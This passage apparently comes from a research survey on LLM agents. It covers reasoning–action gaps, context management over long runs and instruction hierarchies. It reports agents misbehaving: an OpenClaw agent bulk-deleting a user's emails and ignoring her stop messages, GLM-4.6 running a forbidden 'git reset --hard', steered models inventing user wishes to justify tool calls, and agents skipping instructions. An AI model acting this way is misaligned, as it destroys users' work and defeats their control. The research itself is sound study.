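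By these definitions, the greedy choice can differ from the right one only while some button is untried. A model that keeps avoiding the same button repeats the same error at every step, so a few avoided buttons may account for the 64%. When Schmied and colleagues had the models press every button once at the start, results improved a lot. Models trained to imitate UCB did about as well as UCB itself, whether or not the training examples included the written calculation. A model can therefore learn the right actions in this game without writing down any reasons for them.

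Gemma2 dates from 2024 and is not a reasoning model. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, looked for a similar gap in 18 models, many of them newer. Some of their 1,076 tasks need a tool, for example to get live data. Others, such as translation, need none, and the rest mix the two. In one run, the model could only name the tools it would need. In another, it did the task normally and decided whether to call a tool.

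They measured the gap as the share of tasks that a model judged correctly but handled wrongly, minus the share it misjudged but handled correctly. On tasks that need tools, the gap was 42.6 points for the version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning and 2.0 points for the reasoning version. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 44.5 points.

The table shows the percentage of tasks where a model acted wrongly, counting only tasks where it had correctly judged whether it needed tools. These percentages are calculated from the shares that Li and colleagues published.

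| Model | Wrong action when tools were needed | Wrong action when no tool was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 4% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 11% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 6% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 67% |

With reasoning, Qwen and Claude failed less often to use a needed tool, but they still called tools they had judged unnecessary. (The 22% for Qwen without reasoning means little, because the model judged only about 32 of the 398 tool-free tasks correctly.) GPT-5 was the best at avoiding such calls, but it still made them in 41% of the cases where it had judged that it needed no tools.

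An unnecessary tool call can be a sensible double-check, though it adds time and expense. The judgement and the action also come from separate runs with different prompts. A model might say that it needs no tool for a translation, then write during the actual task that it should check one word, and call a dictionary. The call contradicts the earlier judgement but is consistent with the reasoning just before it. An agent that runs a check and then ignores the result is a clearer case of failing to act on what it knows.

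### The belief–action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the gap within a single decision. The agent, the open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. At each step it sees the whole grid but none of its earlier moves.

To estimate what the model "believes" about its position, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes for each token. The probes give a probability for each possible state s of the game. The researchers then fitted a value g(s) to each state so that the values would predict the model's own moves as well as possible. If T(s, a) is the state that follows move a, the belief–action gap is

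R = max E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))],

where a is the move the model made, the maximum runs over all four moves a′, and E averages over the states according to the probes. R is zero when the model makes the best move by its own estimated beliefs and values.

R averaged 0.467 when Okcu and colleagues forced the model to move without reasoning, and 0.268 when it moved after reasoning. But the probes recovered the state less precisely after reasoning. On states outside their training data, they identified the exact position 13% of the time, down from 35%. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the moves more consistent with the available information without making that information more precise.

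The measure is rough. The fitted values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two averages may not be on the same scale. They found more direct evidence in three cases, where the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

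### Decisions visible before the reasoning

An agent's action can match its reasoning and still not depend on it, if the model chose the action first and then wrote reasoning to fit. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early decisions in two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, and for some requests no available tool was suitable.

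The researchers trained probes on the activations just before the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would call a tool. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so a useless probe scores 50%. The best probes scored above 90% for both models on both sets of tasks, and above 95% in three of the four combinations. Scores dipped early in the reasoning and returned to nearly 100% by the end. The decision predicted before the reasoning matched the one predicted at its end more than 80% of the time.

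A high probe score doesn't prove that the model had already decided. If a user asks for the weather and a weather tool is available, almost anyone can predict the call from the prompt. The probe may be detecting that the tool fits the request, and the model could still need to work that out in writing before it acts.

Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore changed the activations as well as reading them. They took the average activation before tool calls, μ₊, and subtracted the average before answers without a call, μ₋. Adding this difference to an activation h, as in

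h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋),

pushes the model towards a tool call when α is positive and away from one when α is negative. At the strongest settings, this steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and the direction. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general.

One request was to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. With steering, it noted the same mismatch, then reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Such justifications were common. Two language models judged how the steered responses differed from the unsteered ones. On one test, they agreed on the type of change in 58 of the cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the reasoning included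 an invented fact, default value or user wish to support the call.

These results show that the direction found before the reasoning can affect the action, but not that the model's state before the reasoning determines it, because the researchers applied the steering throughout the prompt and the whole response. The steered model also wrote different reasoning, which may have led to the different action.

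### Changing the reasoning itself

Okcu and colleagues tested the influence of the text more directly. They took the prompt from one decision, A, and added the opening part of the reasoning from another, B, in which the model had chosen a different move. They then forced the model to choose. Across 396 such pairs, the average probability was between 0.60 and 0.67 for B's move, depending on how much of B's reasoning they used, and between 0.13 and 0.17 for A's move. The model mostly followed B's reasoning, even though the correct grid was in its prompt.

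The high probability is puzzling for the shortest transplants, which contain only the first tenth of B's reasoning, because in normal runs the model gives its eventual move an average probability of 0.35 during that tenth. The chosen pairs may not be typical, or the transplanted text may have confused the model about where it was.

A single sentence could also change the move. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and added a statement that the model's second choice was correct.

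| Probability of the eventual move before the added sentence | Switched to the second choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the interruption itself explains little of the effect.

Training can make a model harder to mislead in this way. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of actions from household tasks in ALFWorld. One action in each pair was taken by an expert and the other was proposed by the model. The model reasoned about the pair and received a reward for choosing the expert's action, whatever its reasoning said. They tested the original and trained models on 400 new pairs. In one condition, they inserted a plausible but wrong argument as if the model had just written it, and the model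 wrote only the choice.

| Condition | Original model correct | Trained model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes its own reasoning | 45.0% | 86.5% |
| No reasoning | 46.3% | 80.8% |
| Wrong reasoning inserted | 2.3% | 50.8% |

The original model took the action favoured by the inserted argument in 82% of cases, and the trained model did so in 28%. The trained model is safer for users because it can recover from a bad argument, but it is harder to monitor by reading its reasoning because it will sometimes act against the written argument.

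Removing the reasoning and replacing it gave very different results here. The original model scored about the same with and without its own reasoning, which could suggest that the text had no influence, yet a wrong argument nearly always misled it. (Equal averages can also hide individual choices that changed in both directions.)

Removing the reasoning can also exaggerate its role. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. With reasoning off, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, that figure fell to 23.2%, but the model then missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. Turning reasoning off puts the model into a different mode with a strong bias towards speaking. If deleting the reasoning changes a decision, the cause may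 be this switch of mode rather than the loss of what the text said.

Mendi and Bent therefore compare complete reasoning with shortened reasoning and with neutral filler. The filler replaces the reasoning with text that contains no argument, much like the placebo thoughts in ReAct prompts. If removing the reasoning changes a decision but replacing it with filler does not, the decision depended on the format, not the argument. Mendi and Bent warn that studies without such a control can overstate the evidence that a model's reasoning reflects how it decided.

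### How an early decision and a real influence can both hold

The probes and the transplants seem to contradict each other, but they measure different things. Let x be the prompt, r the reasoning and a the action. The probability of an action, given only the prompt, is

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r), summed over all the reasoning r that the model might write.

A probe can predict the action before the model writes any reasoning if P(a | x), the probability of the action given the prompt, is close to 0 or 1. A transplant tests whether P(a | x, r) changes when different reasoning replaces r. Suppose 95% of the reasoning a model might write for a prompt recommends a tool call, and the model always does what its reasoning recommends. Predicting the call from the prompt alone would then be right 95% of the time, even though the reasoning completely determines the action. A transplant changes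 the action by supplying reasoning that the model would rarely write for that prompt.

On this view, the early activations affect the action largely by shaping the reasoning, and some of the steering results support this. Steering towards a tool call reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on one test with reasoning on and 29% with it off, and the other comparisons also showed more reversals with reasoning on. If the reasoning only described a decision that was already fixed, it should not make the model easier to steer. However, steering also acts on many more tokens when the model reasons, which could explain the difference.

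Okcu and colleagues provide better evidence because they also edited the activations for up to the last 12 tokens while leaving the reasoning text unchanged. Pushing these activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the activations for all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in only 20.8% of cases. The edits may have had little effect because the text mostly determined the decision, or because the edits were too small or in the wrong place.

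How early a decision forms also depends on the task. Whether a listed tool fits a request is often obvious from the prompt, while finding a route to a key in the grid takes some work. Before any reasoning, the model gave its eventual move in the grid an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 expected from a random choice. Okcu and colleagues tracked the preferred move by cutting the reasoning off at many points and making the model choose each time. The preference changed six times on average, then settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning stated an explicit conclusion, the preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier.

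Once settled, the model's preference stays the same as the model continues its own reasoning, but the added sentence reversed most choices even when the model gave its move a probability of 0.95 or more. In the conversation task, Mendi and Bent found that the decision became readable only during the reasoning. In a version of the model trained to answer directly, the decision was already readable from the prompt.

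A combined experiment could show how much the early activations matter apart from the text. Researchers would steer the model towards a tool call while holding its reasoning fixed to what it wrote before steering. If the model still made the call, the activations would be affecting the decision directly. If it didn't, steering would change the action only when the reasoning changed too.

Reasoning that determines an action may still be a false account of why the model acted. In the "Baby Shark" example, the argument for setting the volume may well have produced the call, but the model wrote that argument because of a vector the researchers had added, which the text doesn't mention. Experiments that change the text also require written reasoning, so they apply to fewer cases as models solve more hard problems without it.

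## What the agent keeps in its context as a run grows

The transplant experiments showed that an agent's written reasoning can strongly affect the action that follows it. By the fiftieth action, the context may also hold the reasoning from the previous 49, along with the tool results and the instructions. It is less clear that the agent still needs this older reasoning, and whoever builds the harness has to decide what stays in the context.

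### Why the context fills up

The harness sends the whole context to the model on every pass. If the opening text has P tokens and each step adds m more, the model reads P + (k − 1)m tokens on pass k. Over n passes it reads a total of

nP + m · n(n − 1)/2.

If a run starts with 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the model reads 103,000 tokens on the fiftieth pass and 2.7 million over all fifty. In a run twice as long, it reads nearly four times as many, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Every model also has a context window, which is the most text it can read at once.

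The simplest policy is to keep everything until the context window is full. A harness can also delete old reasoning and tool results, or have the model summarise the history and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. Or the agent can write what it needs to a file and read it back later.

### Evidence for keeping old reasoning

MiniMax (2025) tells users of its M2 model to send all earlier reasoning back on every pass. It published scores for M2 with and without that earlier reasoning.

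| Test | The agent's job | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| τ²-bench | Serve simulated customers | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | Answer questions with several tools | 75.7 | 67.9 |

*DeepTool* found gains on all seven of its tests, using small Qwen models that run code while they reason. On AIME 2025, a contest with 30 problems, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%, or a little over one more problem solved each time a model takes the contest.

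Both teams had trained their models on runs that included the earlier reasoning. Removing it gives such a model context of a kind it rarely saw in training, which could lower the score even if the deleted text held nothing useful. The results are therefore a good reason to keep the reasoning when using those models, but weaker evidence that agents in general need it. MiniMax also makes an exception in its own search tests, where the harness drops all the model's replies and tool results once a run has used 30% of the context window, so that the search can continue (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*).

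### Evidence for deleting it

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested deletion on DeepSeek V4 Flash, with no further training. After each step, their method splits the new reasoning into paragraphs. A second model, Qwen3.5 9B, reads the run so far and computes its uncertainty about each token of the reasoning,

h = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), summed over every token v that could come next.

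The harness averages h over each paragraph and replaces the lowest-scoring 80% of paragraphs with a "skip" marker, on the assumption that predictable text adds little. It keeps all actions, tool calls and tool results.

The method raised the average score on 260 office, coding, security and web tasks from 69.9 to 71.8 and cut the tokens processed per task from 2.69 million to 2.19 million. On a smaller set of 80 tasks, the researchers also tried deleting all the old reasoning or a random 5% of its tokens.

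| Domain | 260 tasks: all kept | 260 tasks: 80% of paragraphs deleted | 80 tasks: all kept | 80 tasks: 80% of paragraphs deleted | 80 tasks: all deleted | 80 tasks: random 5% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 77.0 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 63.9 | 69.2 | 59.8 |
| Office | 81.8 | 77.6 | 78.9 | 81.1 | 82.0 | 81.1 |
| Security | 47.8 | 70.7 | 44.2 | 72.0 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| Web | 72.1 | 69.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
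| Average | 69.9 | 71.8 | 62.7 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 68.0 |

The average gain on the full set comes entirely from Security, and the score over the other 200 tasks fell by about 4.4 points. Deleting a random 5% of the tokens raised the Security score by 20 points, nearly as much as deleting all of them, so the amount of old reasoning was probably not what held the agent back.

Deleting all of the old reasoning did not lower the score in any domain of the smaller set, which is the best evidence that this agent didn't need it. But each domain in that set has only 20 tasks, and the results are unstable. Deleting 80% of the paragraphs raised the Web score by 19.5 points on the smaller set but lowered it by 2.2 points on the full set.

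The savings were just as irregular. Deleting a random 10% of the reasoning tokens cut total input by 61%, but deleting 20% cut it by 44%. A deletion can change the agent's next action and therefore the length of the rest of the run, which affects total input far more than the deleted text does.

### Reasoning as the only copy

Wang and colleagues propose that old reasoning matters while it is the only record of a plan or an intermediate result, and that it is safe to delete once the agent has put that content into code, a file or a tool call. In the calendar job, the agent needs its thought that 14:30 suits both people until it makes the booking, which records the time in the calendar.

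They tested this by stopping an office task partway, editing the history and letting the agent continue. They then used a set of rules to score the finished work.

| History given to the agent | Score |
|---|---|
| All reasoning kept | 0.872 |
| Only the latest reasoning kept | 0.872 |
| Only the latest reasoning deleted | 0.760 |
| All reasoning deleted | 0.675 |

In a separate test, clearing the agent's reasoning after it had written the relevant code to disk left the score unchanged at 0.759. However, the agent then wrote about two and a half times as much new reasoning to replace what had been cleared.

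Tool results mattered too. When an error message stayed in the context, the agent went straight to editing the code in all nine trials. When the message was hidden, it ran another command in all nine and got the same error. This fits the poor results of a sliding window, which deletes old actions and results along with the reasoning. On 40 tasks, the narrowest window lowered the average score from 67.5 to 56.4 and increased token use by 56%.

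The deletion tests support the proposal, but they are small and their scores are noisy. A second version of the "all reasoning deleted" condition scored 0.815 instead of 0.675, a difference larger than the loss from deleting the latest reasoning. The researchers also examined 265 points in ordinary runs. Where a plan or result existed only in the reasoning, the agent later replanned, reasoned further or worked something out again in 67% of cases, compared with 36% elsewhere. Within the same task, the difference was about 20 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 37). An agent with an unfinished plan would probably do more reasoning anyway, so this comparison can't show that losing the plan would hurt.

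MiniMax's figures fit the proposal fairly well. Keeping the reasoning helped least on software repair, where the work ends up in files, and much more on customer and web search tasks, where a half-formed conclusion may be recorded only in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues' own benchmark fits less well, since Code lost the most on the full set. I think the proposal explains part of the conflict and the models' training explains another part, but none of these experiments separates the two.

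 The safest deletion policy on this evidence keeps the latest reasoning and all tool results that the agent can't cheaply get again.

### The same task with more to read

Reasoning is often a small part of a long context. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) studies what happens when the tool results grow. It uses 15 kinds of office and data task, such as listing a student's final exams in a spreadsheet, and keeps the request the same while adding more courses, emails and records. It measures the size of each environment by the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see all the relevant data, and has 75 test cases at each size.

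| Model | 8K tokens | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

The models missed explicit instructions more often in long runs. One agent was told to record its results in an existing file without changing the column names, but it never opened the file and made up its own columns. Another had to search a shop's whole catalogue but stopped after reading the first 100 of more than 200 products.

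Forgetting explains only part of the decline. A longer list of exams gives the agent more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake fails the task. The harness also kept only the most recent text when the context overflowed. Claude's runs at 128K averaged 433,000 tokens with a window of 200,000, so truncation may sometimes have removed the request itself.

Zeng and colleagues then compared ways of managing the context at 128K.

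| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Delete old tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Delete old reasoning | 37.3% | 28.0% | 12.0% |
| Summarise the history | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Tell the model how much room is left | 41.3% | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| Notes in memory files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Call tools from code | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

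One test case is worth 1.3 points, so the first three alternatives made little difference, except that Gemini passed five more cases when its old reasoning was removed from the context. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, these methods started only at 200,000 tokens, and many runs never got that long. The last method helped all three models. In it, the agent writes a program that calls the tools, goes through every page of results and returns only the answer, so most of the data never enters the context.

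### Rules over fifty turns

A rule can lose its effect even when the task stays easy. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) built 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which a simulated user asks everyday questions and sets rules for the replies. They took the rules from real chat logs and discarded any that models tended to follow without being told, so it is hard to score well by default. A language model judged each reply, and a turn counted as a success only if the reply followed every rule then in force.

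Average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when the user set one rule in the first turn, and by 38% when the user set three. When the user added the three rules one at a time, accuracy fell by 63%, but this figure compares one rule at the start with three at the end. It is fairer to compare the same turn once both groups have three rules, and the models still did worse there when the rules had been added separately. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11, lost 40% when the rules were added one at a time.

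When the user replaced a rule, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even late in the conversation, but then declined faster than before. A long context therefore doesn't stop a model from following a new rule, but models seem to have trouble with rules set many turns ago. Repeating an old rule might have the same effect as replacing it, though Canaverde and colleagues did not test that.

For models with short windows, the first turn may have dropped out of the context. That can't explain why average accuracy still fell by 27% in a mixed condition, where the user added and replaced rules at random and every active rule came from the last 15 turns or so.

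### Instructions that arrive in pieces

SEQUOR's users state each rule in full, but real users often leave out details and supply them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated this with 15 models on six kinds of writing and problem-solving tasks. Performance was 39% lower on average than when the model got the complete instruction in one message. The models' ability fell somewhat, but their reliability fell much more, and they did not recover after a mistake.

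Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models still have the ability to do the task but misread what the user wants. Training results support the first half of that claim. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models that received a task over several turns to behave more like copies of themselves that saw the whole task in one message. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. No stronger model supplied the answers, so the models must already have had the ability.

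### What a summary can leave out

In these tests of long conversations, the instruction usually stays somewhere in the context, but compaction can remove it. When the history reaches a set length, the harness has the model summarize it and replaces the original text with the summary. The model has to predict which details will matter later. A summary of an email-sorting task might list the messages sorted so far but omit a request to wait for approval, because no step has depended on it yet.

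Long runs can go through compaction many times, and each new summary may drop a rule. It may also keep the gist of a rule but leave out an exception or a number. Agents lost such details in HANDBOOK.md, the test with a long rulebook.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her own computer. In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails in bulk. Several messages telling it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

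Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. The explanation that the agent's summary left out an instruction comes from Yue herself. The screenshot she posted shows the agent's commands but not the summary, so it can't confirm this. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, because she sent those messages later.

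The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. If Yue's account is right, those trials could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox never filled the context. A harness can reduce the risk by copying standing instructions word for word into the new context after each summary. For deletions, it can also block the command until the user approves, which works even if the model has lost the instruction.

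## Which instruction prevails when several conflict

An agent may be unable to follow every instruction even when they all stay in its context. Suppose the manager asks the calendar agent for an hour with the finance team on Friday. The developer's system prompt sets meetings at 25 minutes, and according to the project file, finance doesn't meet on Fridays. Each person wrote an instruction without seeing the others, so nobody made a mistake.

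To settle such a conflict, the agent needs to know whose instruction ranks higher and how firmly each person meant theirs. The developer probably intended 25 minutes as a default that the manager could change, but probably didn't want the manager to override a rule against deleting other people's meetings. It is often unclear from the wording whether a rule is a default or fixed.

### A ranking of sources

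Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed a fixed ranking of instructions in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. The system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones. If the instruction opposes them or is unrelated to them, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't continue otherwise. For example, a chatbot that sells cars should answer in Spanish if asked, but it shouldn't become a gardening helper or explain the Navier–Stokes equations.

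The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both kinds of case. For compatible instructions, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish and split it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". They put the pieces at different levels and trained the model to give the answer it would give to the whole request. For conflicts, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. If h is the higher instruction and l the lower one, the model reads both, but its target answer y comes from

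y ~ π(y | h),

where π gives the probability of each answer. The compatible examples are needed because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to ignore every low-ranked instruction. Even with them, the trained model sometimes refused harmless requests.

The training was meant mainly to protect against attackers, so it taught the model to ignore every instruction in a tool result. This makes sense for a web page but is awkward for a coding agent, which may receive legitimate rules as a tool result when it opens the project file with a file-reading tool.

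### When two sources disagree

In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models from 2024 on 3,538 examples, many of which involve conflicting instructions without malicious intent. In one task, the system message contains an instruction to list the verbs in the user's text, and that text contains a request for a Spanish translation. A program scores how well the reply follows the higher-ranked instruction. Each task has three versions, one with everything in a single user message, one with several sources that agree, and one with a conflict.

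| Model | One message | Several sources, no conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

The researchers think GPT-4o's lead probably comes from OpenAI's hierarchy training. Its average includes two security tasks, where it scored 91.2 and 96.7, but it scored only 49.5 when the system message and the user asked for incompatible formats in a single exchange, down from 89.0 without a conflict. One would expect roughly this pattern from training aimed at attackers.

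When models failed on format conflicts, they followed only the lower-ranked instruction 87% of the time. Occasionally they combined the two instructions, as when Claude 3 Sonnet answered the request for verbs with a list of the verbs in Spanish.

The wording of an instruction mattered a lot, although the hierarchy does not take wording into account. On text generation, the models averaged 50.6% when the system message was strict and the conflicting request was mild, but 10.4% when the system message was mild and the request was strict. Timing also mattered, with six models averaging 59.5% on a formatting task when only the previous turn contradicted the system message, but 17.7% when the user's latest message did. Stating the ranking in the prompt barely helped, raising Llama 3.1 70B's average from 14.0 to 17.1 but lowering GPT-4o's score on the tool tasks from 63.2 to 56.0.

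In IHEval, the system message is always binding, so a low score does not always indicate a fault in practice. For example, if a system message asks for short answers and the user wants a long one, many companies would be happy for the user to get it.

### Newer training methods

Developers have since trained models on conflicts more directly. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) point out in *IH-Challenge* that a model can fail a conflict test because it can't do the task at all, and that it can learn to refuse too much. Their dataset, also from OpenAI, is designed for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Training on it raised GPT-5 Mini's average on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Those tests include deliberate attacks on the model, so the gain on conflicts that arise without an attack could be larger or smaller.

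*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses pairs of conflicting instructions for ordinary text processing. For example, if one instruction said to sort a list and the other said to reverse it, a Python program could carry out each, which would give one answer to prefer and one to avoid. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains LLMs to enforce a five-level ranking of instructions and accounts for how severe a violation is. According to that paper, earlier published methods stopped at three or four levels.

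### Up to twelve levels

A few priority levels may not be enough for an agent that reads skill files, nested project files and messages from people with different roles. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from IHEval's) therefore gives each instruction in the prompt a rank. The prompt starts with the rule that rank 1 overrides rank 2, and so on. In a real agent, the harness would assign the ranks according to where each instruction came from. In the paper's test, ManyIH-Bench, the ranks are random, so a model can't rely on habits about which source usually takes priority.

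The test has 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the model writes a short Python program under 12 style instructions, with up to 12 ranks. One instruction might require tabs and another four spaces. The other 426 add conflicts, with up to seven ranks, to the agent prompts that Qi and colleagues collected for AgentIF. A model passes only if it follows every winning instruction and, in the programming tasks, its code works. The second column of scores comes from a version that replaces the ranks with numbers, where the larger number wins.

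| Model | Ranks, lowest wins | Numbers, largest wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2% | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6% | 6.3% |

These scores reflect more than how often models resolve conflicts correctly. The AgentIF tasks leave an average of 12.8 instructions to follow after the conflicts are settled, and even the best model in the original AgentIF usually broke at least one instruction when no conflicts had been added.

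To isolate the effect of the hierarchy, Zhang and colleagues made three versions of the programming tasks with the same number of winning instructions. The first has six levels and no conflicts, the second has eight levels and four conflicts, and the third has 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts. From the first to the third, the scores of six models fell by between 6.8 points (Qwen3.5-9B) and 24.1 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Scores fell in 11 of the 12 steps from one version to the next. The decline reflects the extra conflicts and text as well as the extra levels, because the later versions contain more instructions and a model can ignore the levels in the first version, where nothing conflicts.

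Reasoning helped, but not always. GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% on the programming tasks without reasoning and 60.9% at high effort. The two Claude models did worse at low effort than with reasoning off, then recovered at medium and high. With reasoning off, they worked through each conflict in the visible reply before writing code, but at low effort they didn't. Longer reasoning didn't guarantee a better result either. GPT-5.4 came first on these tasks with a median of about 1,000 reasoning tokens, while Qwen3.5-397B used about 7,000 and came ninth. Qwen often drafted the code and then rechecked every instruction several times without changing its answer.

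The models were also sensitive to changes in the priority numbers that should have made no difference. When the researchers shifted each number by up to three without changing the order, 16.4% of GPT-5.4's results switched between pass and fail. Some of those switches may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Which source wins in a coding agent

In ManyIH-Bench, the model is told which instruction should win. Huang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, separate from their main test of rule-following, to see which instruction wins when the model isn't told. They wrote four pairs of incompatible style rules and placed the two rules in each pair on different instruction surfaces. They then swapped the rules between surfaces so that a preference for one rule wouldn't look like a preference for a surface. Nine models completed 916 runs, of which 889 had a clear winner.

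| Instruction surface | Average rank (1 is best) | Estimated strength |
|---|---|---|
| Project file | 2.22 | +0.65 |
| User instruction | 2.22 | +0.60 |
| System prompt | 2.22 | +0.57 |
| Tool description | 3.78 | −0.53 |
| Skill description | 4.56 | −1.29 |

The strengths come from a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings. If two surfaces have strengths β₁ and β₂, the first wins with probability

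1 / (1 + e^(β₂ − β₁)).

By this formula, a user instruction prevails over a tool description about 76% of the time, a skill description about 87% of the time, and the system prompt about half the time.

The user instruction came last in the prompt but only tied for first place, so position did not decide these conflicts. This differs from the older models tested in IHEval, which strongly favoured the user's latest message. The tie also doesn't match OpenAI's hierarchy, where the system prompt should take priority over the user.

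The order is a tendency across the nine models, and only six showed it exactly when analysed individually. The four style conflicts tested are also a narrow sample. Even if a surface's rules lose conflicts, models don't necessarily neglect them in general. In the main test, models followed rules in skill descriptions more often than rules in system prompts.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a different result for project files in *OCTOBENCH*. They built 32 coding tasks with one conflict each and ran eight models on them. Depending on the model, the system prompt was followed over the project file in 61% to 94% of cases, and the user was followed over the project file in 67% to 96%. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, the models followed the system prompt 36% to 60% of the time. In both experiments, neither the system prompt nor the user reliably prevailed over the other. The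 results for project files differ, and both experiments are too small to settle the question.

The subject of a conflict may matter as much as the source of the instructions. The table below shows how often each model followed the system prompt over the user in three of the situations. The last involves "git reset --hard", a command that can permanently discard work. Each percentage comes from only a few runs.

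| Model | No emoji | At most 300 words | Never run "git reset --hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 0% | 60% | 25% |
| GLM-4.6 | 100% | 33% | 0% |

Six models never ran the forbidden command, though several of them readily broke the word limit for the same user. A single ranking of instruction sources can't describe this behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro refused the command and offered three safer ways to undo the commits. GLM-4.6 appeared careful, checking the state of the project and suggesting backups, but then ran the command anyway.

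### Many sources without a conflict

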